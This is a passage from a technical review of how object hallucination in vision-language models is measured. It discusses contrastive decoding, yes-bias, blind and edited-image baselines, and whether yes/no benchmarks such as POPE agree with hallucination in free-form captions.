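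The best constant is specific to this model and test. On GQA adversarial, where LLaVA-1.5-7B already leans towards "yes", a positive constant would probably lower accuracy. Even on COCO, some of the benefit may come from POPE's faulty labels, which reward answering "yes" more often.

Jayakumar and Thilak tried nine other corrections that work while the model is running, but once they had fixed the readout, none of these improved on the compressed LLaVA-1.5-7B either.

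### The same methods in captions

A constant added to "yes" can't improve a caption, so free descriptions are a useful second test. Bendre and colleagues sampled captions for 500 MSCOCO images and measured the share with at least one hallucinated object (CHAIRs, where lower is better). The greedy captions are the comparison:

| Decoding | LLaVA-1.5-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | InternVL3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
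| Sampling | 57.4% | 31.2% | 33.5% |
| Constraint only | 53.4% | 23.5% | 29.7% |
| Constraint and VCD | 57.2% | 28.8% | 33.5% |
| Constraint and SID | 51.8% | 29.6% | 33.2% |
| Greedy, no contrast | 50.0% | 22.8% | 29.4% |

Adding either contrast to the constraint made the two newer models' captions worse. SID helped LLaVA-1.5-7B slightly, but not enough to match greedy decoding.

This experiment didn't combine contrast with greedy decoding. Two studies did, and their results disagree. Yin and colleagues found that the share of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions with a hallucination rose from 21.6% to 25.4% with VCD and to 24.9% with SID. Huo and colleagues had reported a fall for LLaVA-1.5, from 49.6% to 46.8% with VCD and to 44.2% with SID. The very different baselines suggest that the set-ups differed, perhaps in caption length. Neither study settles whether contrast can reduce hallucination in captions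 produced by greedy decoding.

Bendre and colleagues also replaced the contrast with random numbers of the same average size and spread. LLaVA-1.5-7B hallucinated in 51.4% of captions when random numbers replaced VCD's contrast, and in 57.2% with VCD itself. For SID, the two figures were almost equal (51.5% and 51.8%). The improvements over ordinary sampling therefore don't require any information from a degraded input.

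Their analysis of individual words is less convincing. Among the hallucinated objects that LLaVA-1.5-7B mentioned, VCD had raised the scores of 66.5%. But a word is more likely to appear in a caption if the contrast has raised its score, so this sample is biased toward words with raised scores. When the researchers included all objects among the ten leading candidates at each step, VCD raised the scores of about half of the hallucinated ones. SID behaved as intended on only one of the three models, LLaVA-1.5-7B, where it raised the scores of 59% of the real objects and lowered those of 61% of the hallucinated ones.

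### A partial defence

The VCD, ICD and SID teams do not appear to have published a direct reply to Yin and colleagues. The closest thing to a defence is *CONCOR*, a benchmark from November 2026 by Chen, Li and colleagues. They accept that POPE scores can reward a bias towards "yes", but argue that some contrastive methods do favour the right object when the test removes this advantage.

Their main test shows an image and five objects, only one of which is present according to the labels. It has 2,000 such questions. Since "yes" isn't an option, a general lean towards it can't help. For each question, Chen and colleagues measured whether the contrast raised the present object's score relative to the absent ones. They also included AvisC, a method that builds its degraded version from the model's attention to the image. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B were:

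| Method | Contrast favours the present object | Accuracy | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast | – | 71.1% | – | – |
| VCD | 41.6% | 69.2% | 62 | 100 |
| ICD | 93.6% | 77.5% | 135 | 8 |
| SID | 74.7% | 81.5% | 288 | 81 |
| AvisC | 98.3% | 83.1% | 255 | 15 |

VCD also fails this test, which fits the other evidence against it. SID and AvisC improved accuracy on all four models in the study, while ICD made both versions of InstructBLIP less accurate. Tripling the contrast strength raised AvisC's accuracy on LLaVA-1.5-7B to 87.2% but lowered SID's to 77.2%, because it also magnified SID's mistakes.

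These results count against the claim that contrastive decoding never helps, but they lack an important control, which is greedy decoding without contrast. Chen and colleagues report accuracy under sampling. If the degraded run ranks the objects in the same order as the normal run but with smaller gaps, the subtraction widens the gaps, and sampling picks the top-ranked object more often. Greedy decoding always picks that object, so it might have got some of the corrected answers right without any contrast.

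The same doubt applies to AvisC's result on POPE, where its hit rate rose from 74.4% to 76.0% and its false-yes rate fell from 8.1% to 7.0%. Better vision would improve both rates, but so does removing randomness from decoding. On COCO random, Yin and colleagues raised the hit rate from 73.4% to 76.3% and cut the false-yes rate from 6.2% to 2.1% by switching the same model from sampling to greedy decoding. AvisC's accuracy of 84.5% was also below the 85.5% that Yin's and Bendre's groups each got with greedy decoding on MSCOCO, though differences in set-up could explain that gap.

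### Training on the test's format

Fine-tuning can raise a model's benchmark score by changing what the model sees or by teaching it how to answer that benchmark's questions. The training set in *Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) had about 160,000 yes/no questions in POPE's style, covering the same 80 classes as POPE. The images came from the 2014 edition of MSCOCO, as POPE's do.

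The paper compares ordinary fine-tuning with a version that adds a training signal based on the logit lens, which translates the model's internal state at one position into words. For example, the signal rewards the model when positions inside the labelled box around a cat translate to "cat", and penalises it when positions outside the box do. The aim is to keep the internal state at each position tied to what that part of the image shows.

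A separate experiment tested transfer by fine-tuning on RefCOCO, where the task is to locate a described object, and then running POPE. These are the accuracies on the popular split:

| Model and training data | Before | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the new signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, POPE-style questions | 86.23% | 90.03% | 92.40% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, POPE-style questions | 86.77% | 90.50% | 93.87% |
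| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, RefCOCO | 86.77% | 86.30% | 87.90% |

Ordinary fine-tuning on POPE-style questions raised both models' scores by almost 4 points, but the same fine-tuning on RefCOCO gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B no gain. The new signal still helped, but the total improvement shrank from 7.1 points to 1.1. Most of the larger gain therefore depended on training with the kind of question used in the test. RefCOCO also uses MSCOCO images, so this experiment shows transfer between tasks but not to new images.

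The highest score, 93.87% on the popular split by the tuned Qwen2.5-VL-7B, is suspicious for another reason. Because of the label errors that Neuhaus and Hein found, a model that answered every clear question on that split correctly would still have about 178 answers marked wrong, which limits its accuracy to about 94.1%. The tuned model had only 184 marked wrong. It is much more likely that the model learned some of MSCOCO's labelling patterns in training, including the mistakes, than that it answered almost every clear question correctly.

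The new signal may still improve the model's use of images. After training on RefCOCO with it, LLaVA-1.5-7B's median error in pointing to the centre of an object fell from 13.6 to 9.2 pixels, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it only to 13.0. The test images had no known overlap with MSCOCO, and their object classes didn't appear in the training data. This drop in error is better evidence of improved vision than the much larger gain on POPE. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki give only accuracy for POPE, so readers can't tell how much of that gain came from a change of threshold.

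### Controls for a claimed improvement

Each of these other explanations has a control that can test it:

| Other explanation | Control |
|---|---|
| Less randomness | Use greedy decoding for the baseline and the method, and test any constraint by itself |
| A different threshold | Add a constant to the original model's margins so that its yes-rate matches the method's |
| A lean that happens to suit the test | Include a test on which the original model leans the other way, and one without "yes" and "no" as answers |
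| An effect that any disturbance would have | Replace the method's adjustments with random numbers of the same average and spread |
| Practice with the format or the labels | Fine-tune a second model on the same questions without the new element, then test both on another format, new images and corrected labels |

Researchers should choose the constant on separate questions so that it has no advantage over the method. At the same yes-rate, a method that helps the model tell present objects from absent ones will have a higher hit rate and a lower false-yes rate than the constant. Yin and colleagues also recommend reporting how many right answers a method makes wrong, since a small net gain can come from many corrections and almost as many new errors.

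A method that does no better than a constant can still be useful if its threshold suits the task, for instance when missing an object is worse than a false alarm. But a constant takes much less compute. Huo and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B took 904 seconds to run on the adversarial split with VCD and 494 seconds with ordinary decoding.

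## Does a right answer show that the model used the image?

A model that recognises a kitchen can answer that it contains a refrigerator without detecting one, because most kitchens have one. The answer will usually be correct, but it isn't grounded, because the model would give the same answer if the refrigerator were missing. A polling score counts correct answers whether or not they are grounded.

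Guessing of this kind still uses the image, since the model has to recognize that the room is a kitchen. A model that says "yes" to anything typical of the scene gets most present objects right on every POPE split, but its accuracy on absent objects varies. On the random split it rejects most of them, because few randomly chosen objects are typical of a given scene, so its score could be very high. It does worse on the popular split, because chairs and other common objects suit many scenes. On the adversarial split, the absent objects often appear with the present ones in other images, so the model accepts many of them and scores much closer to 50%. A high adversarial score is therefore better evidence of grounding than a high random score.

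A program that never sees the image could still score above 50%. On the random split, present objects are mostly common ones and absent objects come from the whole list, so answering "yes" to "person" and "no" to "toaster" improves accuracy. The opposite strategy works on the popular split, because the absent objects come from only a few very common classes and a question about a toaster almost always has the answer "yes".

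### Taking the image away

A blind baseline is a model's score without the picture. Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing without Looking*, measured one on 300 POPE questions with seven open models, including LLaVA-1.5-7B, InternVL3-8B and three sizes of Qwen3-VL. Replacing each image with a black one reduced accuracy from 94–98% to 50–57%. On A-OKVQA, whose multiple-choice questions normally have four options, the same models still scored 38–51% with black images, well above the 25% expected from guessing.

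The POPE result shows that these models need an image to do well, but it is weak evidence of what they would guess without one. In a version of the experiment that also allowed the answer "unknown", six of the seven models answered "no" to almost every question about the black image, which is literally correct because the image contains no objects. A better test of guessing would be whether the yes/no margins for a black image are higher for objects in the original photograph than for objects that aren't in it.

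Lan and colleagues also degraded the images without removing them completely:

| Image | Accuracy on POPE, seven models |
|---|---|
| Original | 94–98% |
| Top half black | 85–89% |
| Three quarters black | 76–81% |
| Half image, half random noise | 78–93% |
| One quarter image, three quarters noise | 54–75% |

In a separate test, Lan and colleagues randomly discarded three quarters of the image tokens after the vision encoder had processed the picture. Accuracy fell by about 3% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-4B. They conclude that POPE overstates how much models depend on fine visual detail.

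The figures support that conclusion, but they don't show that the models were guessing. Many objects are large, or appear several times, and remain recognisable in a quarter of the picture. The scoring also kept the original labels, so a model that correctly said "no" about a completely hidden object was marked wrong. Accuracy also understates the effect of blacking out the image. With three quarters of the image black, LLaVA-1.5-7B's hit rate fell from 92% to 61% in the version with "unknown", while its false-yes rate stayed around 5%, so its sensitivity (d′) dropped from about 3.2 to 1.9.

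### Covering or replacing the object

A more specific test changes only the object in question. Lan and colleagues took 117 images whose original answer was "yes" and either covered the object with a black box or had an image editor replace it with something unrelated. The table gives the share of "yes" answers. For comparison, the first column has the false-yes rate on POPE's own absent objects, from the version with "unknown":

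| Model | POPE's absent objects | Object in place | Object under a black box | Object replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4% | 97% | 71% | 63% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12% | 96% | 59% | 50% |
| InternVL3-8B | 2% | 97% | 57% | 37% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 3% | 96% | 74% | 35% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 1% | 99% | 84% | 34% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 1% | 93% | 44% | 27% |

The black box is a doubtful test because a person who saw a box at the end of a dog lead might also say there was a dog. Replacing the object leaves much less reason to infer that it is there. All six models wrongly said "yes" to replaced objects far more often than to POPE's ordinary absent objects, even though the newer models had almost perfect scores on the original questions.

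In 2025, Li and colleagues built a successor to POPE on the same principle. POPEv2 has 500 images from MSCOCO's training set and a copy of each with one object covered by a black patch. LLaVA-1.5-7B said "yes" to 95.4% of the visible objects and 51.0% of the covered ones. In the Qwen2-VL family, the false-yes rate rose with model size, from 5.8% at 2 billion parameters to 22.2% at 7 billion and 35.8% at 72 billion. A stronger tendency to say "yes" explains only part of this increase, since sensitivity (d′) also fell, from about 2.8 to 2.0.

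Li and colleagues then looked for the missing information inside the models. They trained probes on ordinary images to detect whether an object was present, and tested them on the altered ones. Even in the language model's last layer, the probes were right about 95% of the time, compared with about 81% for the model's own answers. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the final step, which turns the internal state into words. The gap suggests that the internal state contains information about the object's absence that the model doesn't fully use when it answers. But a probe has its own threshold for deciding that an object is present, so some of the gap could come from the probe having a better threshold than the model.

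### Removing the object from the scene

For *BEAF*, Moon, Nam and colleagues (2024) erased objects from images and filled the gaps with background. They started from POPE's 500 MSCOCO images and made 1,727 edited versions, each with one class of object removed. Software made the first edits. People then discarded poor results and cleaned up remaining shadows and fragments, because a model that saw a leftover tail would have good reason to report a cat. The full benchmark has 26,118 image-question pairs.

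For each removed object, a model can give four combinations of answers:

- "Yes" before and "no" after, which is right both times. BEAF calls the share of these "true understanding", and it is a form of paired accuracy.
- "Yes" both times, or "no" both times. BEAF calls these two kinds of "stubbornness".
- "No" before and "yes" after, which is wrong both times and counts as "ignorance".

A further score, "indecision", is the share of questions about other objects for which the edit changed a right answer to a wrong one or the reverse. The results below are for models from 2023, with d′ and the criterion (c) calculated from the published yes-rates:

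| Model | "Yes" before | "Yes" after | Paired accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shikra-7B | 83.9% | 31.6% | 52.7% | 1.47 | −0.26 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 84.8% | 51.9% | 33.5% | 0.98 | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.9% | 61.4% | 32.6% | 1.26 | −0.92 |
| mPLUG-Owl2-7B | 96.7% | 72.1% | 24.6% | 1.25 | −1.21 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 96.4% | 72.2% | 24.3% | 1.21 | −1.19 |
| InstructBLIP-13B | 95.5% | 84.7% | 11.1% | 0.67 | −1.36 |

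Removing an object made every model less likely to report it, so all of them used the image to some extent. But most still reported the removed object more than half the time. LLaVA-1.5-7B answered "yes" for 61.4% of the removed objects, compared with about 21% of the other absent objects in BEAF (calculated from the published totals). An image that never had a refrigerator often has a different layout from one that did. Editing out the refrigerator preserves the layout, which probably makes its absence harder to detect.

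Paired accuracy exaggerates some differences between these models. Shikra's paired accuracy is more than twice mPLUG-Owl2's, but its d′ is only slightly higher, and most of the gap comes from mPLUG-Owl2's much stronger yes-bias. InstructBLIP-7B scores slightly higher than LLaVA-1.5-7B on paired accuracy despite a lower d′.

He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, ran a larger test of the same kind, called ROHE. They took the 2017 validation images from MSCOCO and removed only objects that appeared once in an image. People checked that each removal left no trace and that a human could tell the object was gone, which left 5,504 pairs. LLaVA-1.5-7B recognised 99.8% of the objects in the original images but got only 39.2% of the pairs right. This implies that it still reported about 61% of the removed objects, almost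 exactly the BEAF figure. Across 13 models, paired accuracy ranged from 9.3% for InstructBLIP-13B to 68.2% for Monkey-Chat.

LLaVA-1.5-7B got 74.6% of the pairs right for animals and 70.4% for people, but only 12.5% for appliances. This fits the explanation that the model guesses objects from their context, because a kitchen implies a refrigerator much more strongly than a field implies a sheep. Differences in the objects' size and visibility could also contribute.

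He and colleagues suspected that training had taught the models too little about absent objects, so they trained LLaVA-1.5-7B to assign lower probability to its usual answers when the object they describe was missing from the image. Paired accuracy rose to 61.7%. Ordinary preference tuning on the same examples left it at 38.9%, and visual contrastive decoding lowered it to 37.5%. Since the new training also used edited images, the model could have learned to recognise the editing. But its accuracy also rose from 71.5% to 80.2% on the yes/no part of AMBER, a separate benchmark that doesn't rely on removed objects, so recognising edits probably doesn't explain the whole gain.

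### Pairs in which the right answer flips

NaturalBench uses pairs of real photographs instead of edited ones. Each item has two photographs and two questions, and the right answer to each question is different for the two photographs. A model that ignores the images must give the same answer to a question for both photographs, so it gets at least one wrong. The strictest score requires all four answers to be right, which random guessing on yes/no questions achieves 6.25% of the time.

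Wadhawan and colleagues report results for six untuned models on both this test and POPE:

| Model | POPE | NaturalBench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 85.9 | 12.7 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 86.0 | 14.9 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 86.5 | 24.3 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 87.3 | 30.8 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 86.3 | 25.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.3 | 32.0 |

The POPE scores are almost equal, while the NaturalBench scores differ by a factor of 2.5. The low NaturalBench scores almost certainly require all four answers to be right, because Chan and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B answered 60.2% of the individual yes/no questions correctly. Four independent answers at that rate would all be right about 13% of the time. NaturalBench also tests more than whether objects are present, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the POPE score came from guessing.

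*HallusionBench* combines real figures with altered ones. Some of its questions can be answered from general knowledge when the figure is real, but altering the figure changes the right answer. The 951 yes/no questions that Chan and colleagues used for their attention experiments cover optical illusions, text in images and reasoning, and the unmodified LLaVA-1.5-7B got fewer than one pair in ten right. *Vision Language Models Are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the benchmark has 181 altered images, all made by hand, and that GPT-4V led its leaderboard with 31.4%. The top score had risen to 64.5, for GLM-4.5V, in the August 2025 comparison described earlier, although the two figures may not use the same formula.

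### Five-legged dogs and four-striped logos

Vo and colleagues also objected that questions in tests like *HallusionBench* often contain a false statement, so the wording could cause an error that evaluators blame on the image. They instead asked neutral questions about altered versions of familiar things, such as "How many legs does this animal have?" for a dog with five legs. They also altered logos, flags, optical illusions, chessboards and other game boards, and made grids in which one cell broke the pattern.

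Five leading models of early 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini) correctly answered every question about a set of unaltered images. On the altered images, their average accuracy was 17.1%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the familiar version. For animals with an extra leg, accuracy was 2.1%.

Yes/no questions gave similar results. For questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?", the models always answered correctly for the original images but only 25.1% of the time for the altered ones (range 20.6% to 29.6%). This wording is slightly unfair, because an animal with five legs strictly speaking has four. The counting questions don't have that problem, and the models did even worse on them.

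Vo and colleagues then removed the background from the altered images. Counting accuracy rose to 38.1%, and the share of answers that matched the familiar version fell to 35.1%. This is good evidence that the background helped cause the errors, though a plain background also makes things easier to count. For the animals, poor visual encoding is an unlikely explanation, since probes on models' vision encoders could identify the number of legs with 95.3% accuracy. But parts of the benchmark are difficult for people too, with human accuracy under a time limit ranging from about 45% to 96%.

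GPT-5 and Grok-4 did similarly badly when Vo and colleagues added them later. For newer models, the closest test is from July 2026. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, removed an expected part from 118 photographs, such as the engines of an aeroplane. They asked ten models whether the part was clearly visible, visible but hard to see, or not visible. On the original photographs, between 93% and 98% of the answers said that it was visible in some way. The results for five of the models on the edited photographs, where "not visible" is right, were:

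| Model | Not visible | Hard to see | Clearly visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 75.4% | 1.7% | 22.9% |
| GPT-4o | 58.5% | 16.9% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 57.6% | 16.9% | 25.4% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 47.5% | 0.8% | 51.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 44.1% | 39.8% | 16.1% |

Of the ten models, Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate and Claude Sonnet 4.6 the least. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also the least likely to call a missing part clearly visible, so a plain yes/no question could have produced a different ranking. GPT-5.2 did no better than the much older GPT-4o. With only 118 photographs, the 95% confidence interval for a score near 58% is about ±9 points.

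More reasoning didn't help GPT-5.2, which scored 65.3% with no reasoning and 57.6% with the most, though the difference could be due to chance. Guo and colleagues also told the models that an object detector had found nothing. This usually helped, but nine of the ten models still scored below 77% at their best. The message described the detector's confidence as low, which a model could reasonably take as a reason to doubt the detector.

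Expectation may not explain every error here, because some of the parts are hard to identify. Guo and colleagues ran two ordinary object detectors, which, unlike chat models, have no tendency to agree with a question. When they set the threshold low enough for one of them, OWLv2, to find 80.5% of the parts in the original photographs, it was right about only 41.5% of the edited photographs.

### How much do edited images prove?

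Editing can leave traces that could push the answer either way. A shadow suggests that the object is still there, while a smooth patch may look wrong enough to produce a "no". BEAF's indecision score roughly measures how much editing disturbs answers in general. For LLaVA-1.5-7B, an edit changed the correctness of 5.6% of the answers about other objects, while the yes-rate for the removed object fell by 32.5 points, so most of that fall must be specific to the removed object. The control is imperfect because a trace lies where the object was, so it could affect questions about that object most.

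Another objection is that altered images are unusual. Suppose the visual evidence favours five legs over four by 100 to 1, but only one dog in 10,000 has five. Four is still the better guess, by 100 to 1. A model that reasons this way will fail on Vo and colleagues' dogs and do very well on ordinary photographs. But this defence works only if the visual evidence is weak, and counting the legs in a clear picture gives much stronger evidence than 100 to 1. It also doesn't excuse the errors on BEAF, since a table with no chair beside it is ordinary.

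Relying on context is often sensible, but it works badly for people who need to know about exceptions, such as an inspector looking for a missing part. A model that reports a refrigerator only because the room is a kitchen is also of little use to someone who already knows the room is a kitchen.

A persistent "yes" is also easy to overinterpret. If a model reports a chair both before and after its removal, the context was enough to produce the second answer, but the first could still have come from seeing the chair. The yes/no margin can show that the object had an influence even when the answer doesn't change. In Lan and colleagues' experiment, the average margin for present objects fell from 4.56 to 1.05 after replacement, so the object clearly affected the margin even in many cases where the answer stayed "yes".

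These tests add a controlled comparison to an ordinary poll. The question and nearly all of the picture stay the same, so a different answer must come from the edit. The comparison can also be used to filter test cases. For example, *Mechanisms of Object Localization in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses object removal to exclude cases in which a model can detect an object from context alone.

BEAF and ROHE only remove objects, so they don't test whether a model can detect an unexpected one, such as a giraffe in a kitchen. Both are limited to MSCOCO's classes, and their published results are for older open models. Paired accuracy also depends on answer bias as well as grounding. Evaluators can reduce this problem by reporting the yes-rate before and after the edit, and the false-yes rate for ordinary absent objects in the same images.

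## Do yes/no answers agree with what the model writes freely?

A poll is more useful if its answers match what a model writes when nobody names an object. In 2023, Li and colleagues checked this for InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-4, the two models in their comparison that didn't answer "yes" to nearly everything:

| | InstructBLIP | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Objects that got a "no" | 1,303 | 1,445 |
| Of these, mentioned in captions | 0 | 5 |
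| Objects mentioned in captions | 664 | 1,034 |
| Of these, objects that got a "yes" | 664 | 961 |

Li and colleagues took this as evidence that POPE is reliable. These models do rarely contradict themselves, but the first half of the check is easy to pass. If the captions described POPE's 500 images, InstructBLIP mentioned only about 1.3 of the 80 object classes per image, so a caption would seldom include any particular object the model had denied. The second half is more informative, because InstructBLIP said "yes" to every object it had mentioned but to only 55% to 69% of POPE's questions.

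Two of the counts for MiniGPT-4 don't quite match. Of the objects it mentioned, 73 did not get a "yes", but only five of the objects that got a "no" appeared in its captions. The other 68 answers may have been unclear, or the two counts may cover different objects.

A model can also repeat a mistake from its caption when it answers a yes/no question. In the same paper, 2.6% of the objects in InstructBLIP's short captions were hallucinations. At that rate, about 17 of the 664 mentioned objects were absent, and the model confirmed all of them when asked. The check also doesn't cover cases where a model falsely says "yes" to an object that it would never have mentioned.

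Whether a model's yes/no answers match its own free writing is also a separate question from whether both kinds of test rank models the same way. InstructBLIP came first and MiniGPT-4 second on both POPE and CHAIRi, the share of mentioned objects that are hallucinated. But the other three models answered "yes" almost every time, so their order on POPE means little. Yan and colleagues found high criterion validity for POPE, but this concerns people's judgements of the same yes/no answers, so it doesn't show whether those answers agree with what the models write freely.

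### THRONE

Kaul and colleagues designed *THRONE* to measure hallucination in free descriptions. They call hallucinations in response to open requests "Type I" and those in response to questions about a particular object "Type II". In one of their examples, a model correctly denied that a picture of bananas contained apples or oranges, then included both when asked for a detailed description. In another, LLaVA-1.5 didn't mention a traffic light in its description but falsely confirmed one when asked.

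The test has four steps:

1. The vision-language model describes each of 5,000 MSCOCO images in detail.
2. A separate language model reads the description, without seeing the image, and answers a yes/no question about each of the 80 classes.
3. Three sizes of the open language model FLAN-T5 each answer three wordings of the question. A verdict counts only if all nine answers agree, which excludes less than 4% of the verdicts for most models.
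4. Software compares the verdicts with MSCOCO's labels.

CHAIR's word matching would count a person in the phrase "an inviting sight for shoppers", but a language model can detect that the phrase does not place any shoppers in the picture.

Kaul and colleagues treat the verdicts as the model's answers, calculate precision and recall for each class and average them, so that very common classes don't dominate. Their main score combines precision P and recall R but gives more weight to precision:

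F0.5 = 1.25 × P × R ÷ (0.25 × P + R).

For LLaVA-1.5, a precision of 69.9% and a recall of 56.4% give a score of about 67%. CHAIR has no recall term, so a model could get a perfect score by naming one object correctly in the whole test and writing "A natural scene" for every other image.

Kaul and colleagues tested 11 models with about 7 billion parameters each. The rank correlation between THRONE and POPE was only 0.2, or 0.4 with the complete version of POPE, which asks about every class. Their abstract describes the two types of hallucination as "often anti-correlated", but both correlations are positive. They are also imprecise. If the models were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be roughly −0.5 to 0.7 and −0.3 to 0.8.

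The comparison includes three pairs of older and newer versions. According to Kaul and colleagues, the newer ones generally did better on POPE but slightly worse on THRONE. They also ran THRONE on Objects365, which developers rarely use for training, and there the decline disappears:

| Older → newer version | THRONE, MSCOCO | THRONE, Objects365 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter-v2 → v2.1 | 68.7 → 68.1 | 42.8 → 42.8 |
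| MiniGPT-4 → MiniGPT-v2 | 75.5 → 75.2 | 44.9 → 46.8 |
| LLaVA-1.3 → LLaVA-1.5 | 76.5 → 66.8 | 45.9 → 48.4 |

LLaVA-1.5 ranked ninth on MSCOCO and second on Objects365. Kaul and colleagues reported a rank correlation of 0.90 between the two datasets after excluding one outlier, probably LLaVA-1.5. With all 11 models included, the published scores give a correlation of about 0.70. These results support the claim that progress on POPE does not necessarily improve descriptions, but they are weak evidence that it makes descriptions worse.

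Yes-bias may be one reason for the mismatch between the two LLaVA models' results. LLaVA-1.3's precision and recall on POPE imply that it said "yes" to about 71% of the absent objects, compared with 20% for LLaVA-1.5. Yet LLaVA-1.3 had the higher precision in its MSCOCO descriptions, at 79.9% against 69.9%. A strong yes-bias sharply lowers a POPE score, but it doesn't affect descriptions in the same way because the model isn't answering a yes/no question.

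### When one improves and the other doesn't

Kaul and colleagues then trained LLaVA-1.5 to list present and absent objects, with rough positions, before it answered. Training with labels from MSCOCO and Visual Genome raised its THRONE score from 66.8 to 84.1, but its F1 on POPE rose only from 86.1 to 86.7. The POPE precision and recall imply that the false-yes rate fell from about 20% to 10%. F1 rose so little because the model also missed more of the present objects.

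Some of the disagreement between polls and descriptions therefore comes from the choice of F1, but not all of it. When the trained model skipped the listing step at test time, its THRONE score was still 78.6, while its POPE false-yes rate was about 17%, only slightly lower than before training.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *AMBER*, put both forms into one benchmark. One part asks for descriptions, and the other has yes/no questions about objects, attributes and relations. The scores for descriptions include the share that contain a hallucination and the coverage, which is the share of labelled objects that a description mentions. Wu, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Generate, but Verify*, report AMBER, POPE and CHAIR results for three models. CHAIRs is the share of captions with at least one hallucinated object:

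| Model | AMBER, yes/no F1 | AMBER, descriptions with a hallucination | POPE F1 | CHAIRs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B, fine-tuned | 87.7 | 35.9% | 87.1 | 45.8% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 74.7 | 36.4% | 85.9 | 50.0% |
| LLaVA-MORE-8B | 71.6 | 36.6% | 85.1 | 52.0% |

The order of the models is the same in every column, but the gaps between them are very different. On AMBER, the yes/no scores span 16 points, while the hallucination rates in descriptions span less than one. Attribute and relation questions may account for part of this difference, since the hallucination rate only counts objects.

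Models with similar POPE scores can also differ widely in how often their captions contain hallucinations. LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B had nearly equal POPE scores in Wadhawan and colleagues' tests. In Bendre and colleagues' tests with greedy decoding, 50.0% of LLaVA-1.5-7B's captions contained a hallucination, compared with 22.8% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's. The two groups used different set-ups, and caption length could explain some of the difference, but the POPE scores don't show a gap that large.

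### Methods that reduce hallucination

Wu and colleagues also compared methods for reducing hallucination in LLaVA-1.5-7B. Their own method, REVERSE, trains the model to flag doubtful phrases, then goes back and rewrites them as it generates text. EOS trains the model to end its descriptions sooner, while HA-DPO and HALVA train it to prefer correct descriptions to hallucinated ones. The other methods change how the model chooses its words, without retraining:

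| Method | Retraining | CHAIRi | CHAIRs | POPE F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 15.4% | 50.0% | 85.9 |
| DoLa | No | 14.1% | 51.6% | 85.7 |
| VCD | No | 14.9% | 48.6% | 84.5 |
| OPERA | No | 14.6% | 47.8% | 85.5 |
| MemVR | No | 13.0% | 46.6% | 85.9 |
| AGLA | No | 14.1% | 43.0% | 86.0 |
| HALVA | Yes | 11.7% | 41.4% | 84.8 |
| EOS | Yes | 12.3% | 40.2% | 86.0 |
| HA-DPO | Yes | 11.0% | 38.2% | 86.9 |
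| REVERSE | Yes | 10.3% | 37.0% | 85.9 |

Only HA-DPO clearly improved both captions and POPE scores. HALVA improved captions but worsened the POPE score, and REVERSE had the best captions but no gain on POPE. CHAIRs and POPE agree somewhat, with a rank correlation of about 0.5 over the ten rows.

The POPE scores hardly distinguish these methods, though. They span 2.4 points, and all of them fall within the 95% confidence interval that Wu and colleagues give for REVERSE, 82.8 to 88.5. The CHAIRs scores span almost 15 points, but with 500 captions, a difference of two or three points could also be due to chance. Many of the figures come from earlier papers, which adds uncertainty.

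Wu and colleagues set REVERSE to flag phrases much more readily in captions than in yes/no answers, and they point out that rewriting a one-word answer offers little room for improvement. A method can therefore improve descriptions by choosing different words, an option it doesn't have in a yes/no test.

The yes/no tests don't always agree with each other, either. HALVA lowered LLaVA-1.5-7B's POPE score by 1.1 points but raised its score on AMBER's yes/no questions from 74.7 to 83.4. DoLa lowered the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL-3B's POPE score from 87.1 to 78.8 but raised its score on AMBER's yes/no questions to 89.0.

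MiniGPT-4's results on yes/no questions and on captions sometimes change together and sometimes don't. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) found in *Nullu* that VCD, the contrastive method described earlier, reduced the share of MiniGPT-4's captions containing a hallucination from 32.4% to 29.0%, which is within the variation between runs. On the yes/no questions in POPE's random split, the model's F1 fell from 73.1 to 64.7 with VCD.

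Nullu edits the model's weights to remove patterns that distinguish hallucinated descriptions from true ones. It lowered CHAIRs to 21.4% and raised F1 on POPE to 77.5. These improvements are weak evidence that the two measures agree, because most of the gain on POPE came from a change in the model's threshold for answering yes. The false-yes rate fell from 68% to 24% and the hit rate from 97% to 79%, while sensitivity (d′) rose only from about 1.4 to 1.5.

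*Mitigating Object Hallucination via Concentric Causal Attention* (Xing, Li and colleagues, 2024) also reports gains on both measures. Its POPE baseline is Leng and colleagues' score for sampled answers, whereas its main CHAIR comparison uses greedy decoding. Much of the 5.9-point gain in F1 on MSCOCO could therefore come from decoding, and its size isn't comparable with the 3.2-point fall in CHAIRs.

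### Asking about an object and waiting for a mention

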